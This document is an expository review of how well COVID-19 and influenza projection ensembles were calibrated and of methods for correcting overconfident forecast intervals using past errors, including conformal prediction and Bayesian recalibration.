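| 1–4 | Vaccine supply and restrictions | About average |
| 6–7 | Delta | The worst of any period |
| 9 | Vaccinating children | Better than rounds 6–7 |
| 11–12 | Omicron | Close to the observed course for three months |
| 13 | Waning immunity and a hypothetical variant | Poor, and quickly worse at longer horizons |
| 14–16 | Boosters and immune escape | Good; the size of waves was roughly right, their timing less so |

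The projections for the Delta wave show how hard it can be to tell whether an error came from the scenario or the model. Round 6 assumed that Delta was 20% or 60% more transmissible than Alpha, and round 7 assumed 40% or 60%. Most later estimates fell within those ranges, yet even the projections from the pessimistic scenarios were too low. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, such as its serial interval, and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. The scenarios varied two factors, and none of these was one of them. They were therefore errors in the models' assumptions, but the organisers could have included them in the scenarios.

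In round 13, the specified average duration of immunity and its minimum level agreed with later research. The models' projections still differed widely because some models were very sensitive to exactly how protection declined toward that minimum, so teams can follow the same scenario exactly and still simulate different epidemics.

Omicron was easier to project because early data were already available from South Africa, behaviour changed relatively little, and the variant evaded immunity so well that differences in prior immunity mattered less. The good results therefore show that models can project the effect of a variant that has already appeared elsewhere, which is easier than allowing for one that nobody has seen.

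### Does the selection flatter the projections?

Excluding the weeks after an unexpected variant appeared makes the intervals look more reliable than they were for planners. In the seven rounds with such weeks, the ensemble's score was as good or better without them in 64 of 84 comparisons, partly because the remaining projections had shorter horizons.

Coverage over all weeks, including the 79 that were removed, could easily be several points below the published figure. As a rough calculation, suppose every week counts equally. If the 95% intervals contained half the outcomes in the removed weeks, coverage for cases would fall from 79% to about 73%. If they contained none, it would fall to 62%. Neither figure is an estimate of what happened.

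Choosing the closest scenario afterwards seems to matter less. The researchers chose by comparing assumptions with events, not by comparing scores. If the models had been well calibrated and the choice correct, projections for the selected scenarios and weeks should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, projections with less realistic assumptions or with the excluded weeks restored scored better, so the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

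Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble2*, avoided choosing a scenario by combining all four in each of ten rounds between the fifth and the sixteenth. They took the median of the four values at each probability level. The combination's typical weighted interval score was between 2% lower and 25% higher than that of the best scenario in each round, which nobody could have identified beforehand. In three rounds the combination beat all four scenarios. Knowing the best scenario in advance would therefore have improved the projections somewhat, but not greatly.

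Bay and colleagues found that projections from the hub's trimmed pool, combined across scenarios, were generally well calibrated except in the two Delta rounds. In round 12, the pooled projections' 95% intervals contained 94% of state-level outcomes, while those of single models, combined across scenarios in the same way, contained between 19% and 86%.

This is encouraging, but it is not an unconditional forecast. The median of four values lies midway between the second and third, so the size of the most pessimistic scenario's upper limit does not affect the combined limit. If the four upper limits are 10,000, 12,000, 20,000 and 30,000 admissions, the combined limit is 16,000. Bay and colleagues also left out the weeks after unanticipated variants appeared, so their result tests the effect of choosing a scenario but not the effect of excluding surprises.

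In the *Peer Review File* for the hub's evaluation, the reviewer Daniel Sledge raises the second problem, asking whether a new variant's arrival is the moment that should concern people most. The researchers reply that 22 weeks is long enough to act on, that projections can be useful without matching events, and that the Omicron rounds had the best results. The last point only partly answers the question, since those rounds began after Omicron was known and the 79 excluded weeks are the ones in which the variant was a surprise.

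Howerton and colleagues also compared the ensemble's projections with the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts. The forecasts had newer data for most of the period, but the projections covered several scenarios and were scored on the one that proved closest in hindsight. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this could "tip the scales" towards the projections. The forecasts still did better overall. The projections' weighted interval scores were 48% higher (worse) for cases, 41% higher for admissions and about twice as high for deaths.

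The projections and the four-week forecasts both correctly predicted whether counts would rise, fall or stay flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The projections' median predicted only 24% of increases.

### England's medium-term projections

England's government used projections with a shorter range and only one scenario. From August 2020, a group of academic and government modellers issued weekly projections of hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths for the next four to six weeks. The organisers asked every team to assume that nothing would change except the population's immunity, so ministers could see where current policy was leading. Teams could still include expected vaccinations and known events such as school terms.

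*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group combined the models. Each team submitted the 5th to 95th percentiles of its posterior predictive distribution, in steps of five. The group fitted a skewed normal curve to each set and averaged the curves with equal weights, which gives a linear pool without trimming. The group required at least three models and could reject any that had a clear fitting error or behaved in an epidemiologically impossible way.

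The evaluation covers November 2021 to December 2022, when several Omicron waves passed through England. Manley and colleagues measured coverage from one to 21 days ahead:

| Daily count | The mixture's 50% intervals | The mixture's 90% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital admissions | Closest to nominal about seven days ahead; best of all models overall | Closest to nominal about seven days ahead; one model slightly better under four days |
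| Occupied beds | Better than every single model beyond seven days | Coverage too high under 12 days; better than every single model beyond that |
| Deaths | Coverage too high, but closer to nominal than any single model's | Coverage too high, but closer to nominal than any single model's |

EpiNow2, the renewal-model package that the Wisconsin team also used, was the single model that beat the mixture at very short horizons. The models with the narrowest intervals for admissions had the lowest coverage. They came from Manchester, from Imperial College London, and from Public Health England and Cambridge, whose model had already produced intervals that were too narrow for London in May 2020. The mixture's intervals were among the widest.

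No model consistently outscored the mixture. Over the whole period, only one model had a better median relative score for admissions, and the mixture's worst round was not as bad as any model's worst. But all the models tended to project too many admissions, especially around the peaks, and none projected that the waves would keep returning roughly every ten weeks.

Manley and colleagues caution that these projections were not intended to be scored as forecasts. If ministers impose restrictions because a projection shows full hospitals, and admissions then fall, the error is not evidence against the model. They argue that this distinction matters little here because England had almost no legal restrictions during the period.

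That argument covers only part of the assumption. The last restrictions ended on 24 February 2022, more than three months into the evaluation, and people can change their behaviour without a legal order. New Omicron subvariants also drove the later waves. Unlike the US evaluation, this one was not limited to weeks when the assumptions held, so its coverage figures reflect both model errors and changes that the teams had been told to ignore.

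The English record also has a gap at the most uncertain moment. In early January 2022, as the first Omicron wave peaked, the group's combined projection for admissions ran only two weeks ahead, so there is no longer-range projection from that date to score. There was no combined projection for beds or deaths. The two-week admissions projection had the worst score of the whole period.

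## Correcting intervals with past forecast errors

After a few months of issuing forecasts, a forecaster can use the record of how often they missed, and by how much, to correct the next interval without knowing what was wrong with the model. The correction works well while errors stay similar from month to month and is least reliable when an epidemic changes direction.

### Models revised as the data arrive

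Picard and Osthus (2022) argue in *Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models* that most forecast intervals are too narrow because forecasters misapply textbook methods. Both are statisticians at Los Alamos, and Osthus also worked on the laboratory's influenza models. A textbook prediction interval assumes that the forecaster chose the model's form without looking at the data and that the model is right. A Bayesian interval also assumes that the prior does not depend on the data and expresses everything the forecaster knows.

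Modelers usually revise their models during a new epidemic. A team might start with an influenza model, fit it to the first weeks of COVID-19 data, change it where it fits badly, and repeat this a few weeks later. Each change brings the model closer to past data, so its remaining errors on those data are smaller than the errors it will make on new data. The published interval allows for uncertainty about the final version's parameters but not about the choices that led to that version.

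The explanation is plausible, but Picard and Osthus do not test it against others, such as changes in behaviour. Models can be overconfident even when they are not revised. The two models that Rama and colleagues tested on London deaths kept the same equations throughout, yet their 90% intervals contained fewer than half the outcomes. The proposed remedy does not depend on the cause of the overconfidence.

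### Overconfidence in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Picard and Osthus measure the problem with an overconfidence factor:

overconfidence factor = (1 − actual coverage) / (1 − nominal level)

If a 95% interval contains 85% of outcomes, 15% fall outside it instead of the expected 5%, so the factor is 15/5 = 3. A calibrated forecast has a factor of 1.

Picard and Osthus calculated this factor for 20 models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using forecasts of cumulative deaths one week ahead from June 2020 to March 2021. Factors between 3 and 10 were typical, and many were higher. For a 95% interval, a factor of 3 means 85% coverage and a factor of 10 means 50%. Each model had about 2,000 forecasts, which Picard and Osthus call overwhelming evidence. The exact factors are less certain than they would be with 2,000 independent forecasts, because states share epidemic waves, but nearly every model's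 intervals had coverage that was too low.

The factors were worse at higher nominal levels. This does not require a separate explanation, because it happens whenever all of a model's intervals are too narrow by the same proportion. If errors are normal and every interval is half as wide as it should be, the results are:

| Nominal level | Actual coverage | Overconfidence factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
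| 50% | 26% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 4.1 |
| 95% | 67% | 6.5 |
| 98% | 76% | 12.2 |

Models with narrower 95% intervals were not more accurate. The average interval width ranged up to about 500 deaths, while the average error was mostly between 50 and 70 deaths, with no visible link between the two. If errors are normally distributed, an average error of 60 deaths requires 95% intervals that average about 295 deaths wide. This comparison is between models, so it does not show whether any one model gave wider intervals for its harder forecasts.

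### Reading the interval from different levels

The remedy uses the position of each past outcome in its predictive distribution. Picard and Osthus measure this position from the top, as the probability that the forecast gave to a higher count than the one that occurred. For COVID-19 deaths in the 50 states, it works like this:

1. Collect the positions of all outcomes that became known in the last 14 days. With daily forecasts for 50 states, that makes 700 values.
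2. Sort them and find the two levels that have 2.5% and 97.5% of the values below them.
3. Use those two levels as the ends of today's 95% interval in every state.

In their example, 2.5% of the 700 values are below 1% and 97.5% are below 98%. Today's interval therefore runs from the forecast's 2nd percentile (the count with a 98% chance of being exceeded) to its 99th (the count with a 1% chance of being exceeded), instead of from the usual 2.5th to the 97.5th. If a state's forecast is normal with mean 100 deaths and standard deviation 20, the interval widens from 61–139 to 59–147. The upper end moves further because more of the recent outcomes were surprisingly high than surprisingly low.

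The method assumes that errors today behave like those of the past two weeks. If they do, the expected coverage across the 50 states is correct even if the states' errors are strongly correlated, because correlation does not change the expected value of an average. Correlation does affect how far coverage on a single day can stray from that expected value. Because all states use the same two levels, a state with unusually large errors can have low coverage every week.

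Correcting a badly overconfident model can also require percentiles too extreme to read from its forecast. If its intervals are half as wide as they should be, the correct 95% interval runs from about the 0.004th to the 99.996th percentile of its forecast. A forecaster with 10,000 simulated epidemics would expect fewer than one beyond each end. The Forecast Hub's lists of quantiles stop at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

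### The COFFEE model before and after

Picard and Osthus tried this correction on COFFEE, a Los Alamos model that Osthus helped develop. Castro, Fairchild and colleagues (2021) explain in *COFFEE* that the model forecasts daily reported cases and deaths, fitting each region separately. It extends the current growth rate in the short term and assumes that a long rise or fall in deaths will eventually reverse.

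The test replayed ten months of forecasts, correcting each one with the errors known at the time. In Picard and Osthus's charts, COFFEE's overconfidence factors one week ahead reached about 4 before the correction and were much closer to 1 after it. Two and three weeks ahead, they reached about 8 before the correction, and some overconfidence remained after it. If the largest factors belonged to the 98% intervals, as in the table above, those intervals contained about 92% of outcomes one week ahead and as few as 84% at longer horizons before the correction.

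The correction works less well at longer horizons because the errors are older. The latest 14 days of errors in two-week forecasts come from forecasts issued 14 to 27 days ago. For four-week forecasts, they would come from forecasts issued 28 to 41 days ago, when the epidemic may have been in a different phase. Picard and Osthus chose the 14-day window after a brief look at several lengths, so hindsight may have improved their results a little.

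### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods also set the width of an interval from past errors. Suppose a model predicts 300 deaths next week and we know how far its last 19 forecasts missed. For a 90% interval, we take the 18th smallest error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 70 deaths, the interval is 230 to 370.

The guarantee behind this rule requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 errors, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 70. The guarantee then holds however wrong the model is. But epidemic forecast errors are rarely exchangeable, because large ones cluster in the weeks of rapid growth.

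Conformal methods can also correct the intervals around estimates. On simulated influenza, standard 95% bands for the current reproduction number, R, contained the true value only 51% of the time, according to *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026). Bands based on past errors had coverage within an average of 4 percentage points of the nominal level. In a real epidemic, researchers have to measure the errors against later estimates of R.

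Some newer methods drop the assumption of exchangeability, but they also promise less. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that without any assumptions, only infinitely wide intervals could guarantee coverage at each date. They aim for the right coverage in the long run instead. Their simplest method changes the allowance for error, q, after every outcome:

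qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η × (missₜ − α)

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the intended share of misses, and η sets the speed of adjustment. For an 80% interval with η = 50 deaths, each miss adds 40 deaths to q and each success subtracts 10. The allowance stays level only if there is one miss for every four successes, which is 80% coverage.

If no error exceeds b, the share of misses after T forecasts differs from α by at most (b + η)/(ηT). Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent error. If b is ten times η, the bound is 11/T, so after 100 weekly forecasts an 80% interval must have covered between 69% and 91% of outcomes. That is a loose guarantee after almost two years, and it does not apply to any particular week. A forecaster could meet the guarantee by issuing an infinitely wide interval four weeks out of five and an empty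 one in the fifth.

### A bad winter in California

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a fuller version on the Forecast Hub ensemble's four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, from late 2020 to late 2022. This version also adjusts the intervals based on the running total of misses and uses a second model to predict the next error from recent errors, cases and deaths in all 50 states.

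| 80% intervals | Original ensemble | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage in the worst ten weeks, winter 2020–21 | 20% | 70% |
| Coverage over the whole period | 82% | 86% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Average width in deaths | 625 | 858 |

The ensemble's overall coverage was already close to 80%, so checking the average would have revealed nothing to correct. The correction helped by widening or moving the intervals in the weeks when they were failing. It also made them 37% wider on average, and somewhat too wide overall.

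The improvement was possible because the winter wave reached most states at similar times, so errors in other states helped predict those in California. The test was retrospective, and the researchers chose several settings by rule of thumb. They warn that predicting errors can make intervals less stable when the errors have no pattern to learn.

Better coverage often requires wider intervals. *pyconformal* (2026) tests multi-step intervals on three series unrelated to epidemics, using only errors already known when each forecast was made. These intervals reach their stated coverage by being wider.

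### When the errors change sign

A correction can make an interval worse at a turning point. Suppose a model predicts too little change, so that on a logarithmic scale outcomes average 0.1 above its forecasts during the rise and 0.1 below them during the fall, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares uncorrected 95% intervals with those produced by two corrections learned during the rise.

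| Interval | Coverage during the rise | Coverage just after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 83% | 83% |
| Shifted upwards by 0.1 | 95% | 48% |
| Widened equally on both sides | 95% | 95% |

Shifting the interval keeps it narrow but fails when the bias reverses. Widening it by 35% works in both phases here, but would not work if errors also became larger at the peak.

For seasonal influenza, a forecaster can learn from the same phase of earlier epidemics. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021) corrected forecasts from 27 US influenza models over nine seasons. To correct a forecast made in week 6, they checked where outcomes had fallen within the forecast distributions from weeks 3 to 9 of the other seasons. They then gave more probability to the parts of the new distribution where outcomes had often fallen.

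For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, this correction left 25 of the 27 models almost perfectly calibrated and improved nearly every model's logarithmic score. The other two models were very similar to each other and did worse than spreading probability evenly over all outcomes. Correcting the combined forecast worked better than correcting the individual forecasts before combining them, and the gain was about as large as that from two more days of data.

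The correction for one week of a season used 616 outcomes, from 7 weeks, 11 locations and 8 other seasons. Because these outcomes came from only eight epidemics, they provide less evidence than 616 independent outcomes would. Some of the eight seasons also came later than the one being forecast. Matching by calendar week assumes that influenza will arrive at about its usual time, which it did not do in autumn 2022.

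Corrections were less reliable for the start, timing and height of the season's peak, where they improved only about three-quarters of the models. Late in a season, forecasters already know when the peak occurred, so their forecasts of it are nearly certain and correct. A correction fitted to those easy forecasts makes forecasts from earlier in the season too confident.

### A new outbreak has no error record

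With fewer than 19 past errors, the basic conformal rule cannot give a finite 95% interval. A team that starts issuing weekly four-week-ahead forecasts in week 1 will not know its 19th error until week 23. Pooling errors from many places gets to 19 sooner, but if those places are all in the same first wave, the errors still come from only one wave.

Simulated epidemics can replace a missing record of past errors. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (2026) uses them to correct intervals for epidemic parameters, drawing each simulation's true parameters from within 50% of published values. The coverage guarantee then holds on average over the simulated epidemics. When the true parameters were set to the published values, one estimation method's 90% intervals contained them 96% to 100% of the time in all but one of the models, because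 those cases were easier than average. Coverage could fall below 90% in a harder case.

Byun, Yoon and Chang (2026), in *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration*, used simulated errors to set the width of bands for a measles outbreak in Malawi in 2010. Their SEIR model has 21 age groups and six unknown parameters. The method has four steps:

1. A neural network trained on simulated outbreaks draws plausible parameters for the real one.
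2. The researchers simulate 100 outbreaks from such parameters and distort each with a random discrepancy.
3. They find the smallest selection of parameter draws whose bands miss at most about 9% of weeks, on average, in the simulated outbreaks. The limit is slightly below 10% to allow for having only 100 simulations.
4. They apply the same selection rule to the real outbreak.

They compared two versions of this method with a standard Bayesian model that includes a discrepancy term and is fitted by MCMC. All bands had a nominal level of 90%.

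| Method | Weeks missed | Average width in cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian discrepancy model | 3.4% | 3,527 |
| New method, first version | 13.8% | 2,540 |
| New method, second version | 13.8% | 3,157 |

Byun and colleagues counted only weeks with at least 300 cases. The percentages imply 29 such weeks, of which the Bayesian band missed one and the new bands missed four. A correct 90% band would miss about three on average. Even if weeks were independent, it would miss at most one 20% of the time and at least four 33% of the time, so these results do not show that either method has the wrong coverage. The 200 simulated tests with a simpler model are better evidence. In those tests, the Bayesian bands missed no points and were about five times as wide as the new bands, which missed 12% and 7% of points.

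None of the Malawi bands is a forecast, because the researchers fitted the models to the complete outbreak. The guarantee also requires the real outbreak to be exchangeable with the simulated ones, which nobody can check from a single outbreak. The new bands' misses clustered around the peak and in the late decline, where the real outbreak was less symmetrical than the model allows and simulated errors were a poor substitute for real ones.

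### Should a Bayesian recalibrate?

A strict Bayesian may object to any such correction. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that coherent forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. Forecasters are coherent if their probabilities never commit them to a set of bets that is sure to lose.

Dawid concludes that recalibrating forecasts is incoherent if they already take everything into account, including all earlier misses. Suppose a forecaster issues such a 95% interval each week. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the next interval has a 95% chance of containing the outcome whatever happened before, so it needs no correction even after 20 misses in 40 weeks. A forecaster who wants a wider interval is admitting that the calculated one was not really their 95% interval.

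The theorem also applies to any subset of weeks that the forecaster can pick out in advance, such as weeks that follow a rise in cases. A coherent forecaster expects 95% coverage in those weeks too. Recalibration based on all weeks does not ensure this, so it can correct the average coverage while the intervals still fail when cases are growing.

Dawid nevertheless thinks forecasters should recalibrate. A coherent forecaster has to give long-run miscalibration a probability of zero, even though it is clearly possible, and Dawid finds this unacceptable. He thinks forecasters should treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical system someone else had built, and change or replace them when they fail. Dawid admits that recalibrating is "intrinsically incoherent" and isn't guaranteed to give better results.

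Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, defends the coherent view. Coherence requires beliefs to be consistent, not accurate, and no finite run of misses can prove long-run miscalibration. Forecasters who have already decided how to respond to every possible observation have no reason to change their minds when one occurs. But Kadane says that no human could list all those responses, which weakens the defence in practice. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, likewise find that coherent forecasters with full feedback always expect to be calibrated, and suggest that training people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

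Dawid left open whether coherent beliefs could also correct themselves whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that they could not. For any forecasting rule, one can construct a sequence of outcomes for which it is miscalibrated, such as one in which rain follows 80% of the forecasts that give it a 30% chance. Epidemics do not systematically contradict forecasts in this way, although people who hear a forecast may change their behaviour and make it wrong. The result does not apply to the conformal rule that adjusts q, because that rule guarantees only average coverage at one level and can widen its intervals as far as necessary.

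The case for recalibrating epidemic forecasts is strong, because a model's output doesn't capture everything its modellers believe. Few modellers would bet at the odds implied by a model that holds transmission constant. They can coherently learn from its past errors by treating its bias as another unknown. Suppose the prior for the bias on a logarithmic scale has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and each forecast also has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. If the first four forecasts are too low by an average of 0.15 on that scale, the posterior mean of the bias is 0.12, and the next forecast is raised by about 13%. This method works after four errors instead of 19, but it relies on the prior and on the bias staying the same.

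Recalibration corrects each count separately, so it does not show how errors in successive weeks are correlated. A hospital that needs a 95% interval for total admissions over the next month cannot get one by adding up four corrected weekly intervals. The width of a corrected interval also no longer shows how much uncertainty comes from the data, the parameters, the model or chance.

A compromise is to use a Bayesian model to set the relative widths of the intervals and past errors to set their overall scale. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) tests this on hospital data with a 95% target. Conformal intervals of equal width contained at least 96% of outcomes in the easier four-fifths of cases but only 82% in the hardest fifth. The combined method raised coverage in the hardest fifth to 91%, with slightly narrower intervals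 on average. In an epidemic, this would help only if the Bayesian model produced wider intervals for the weeks that turned out to be hard to forecast.
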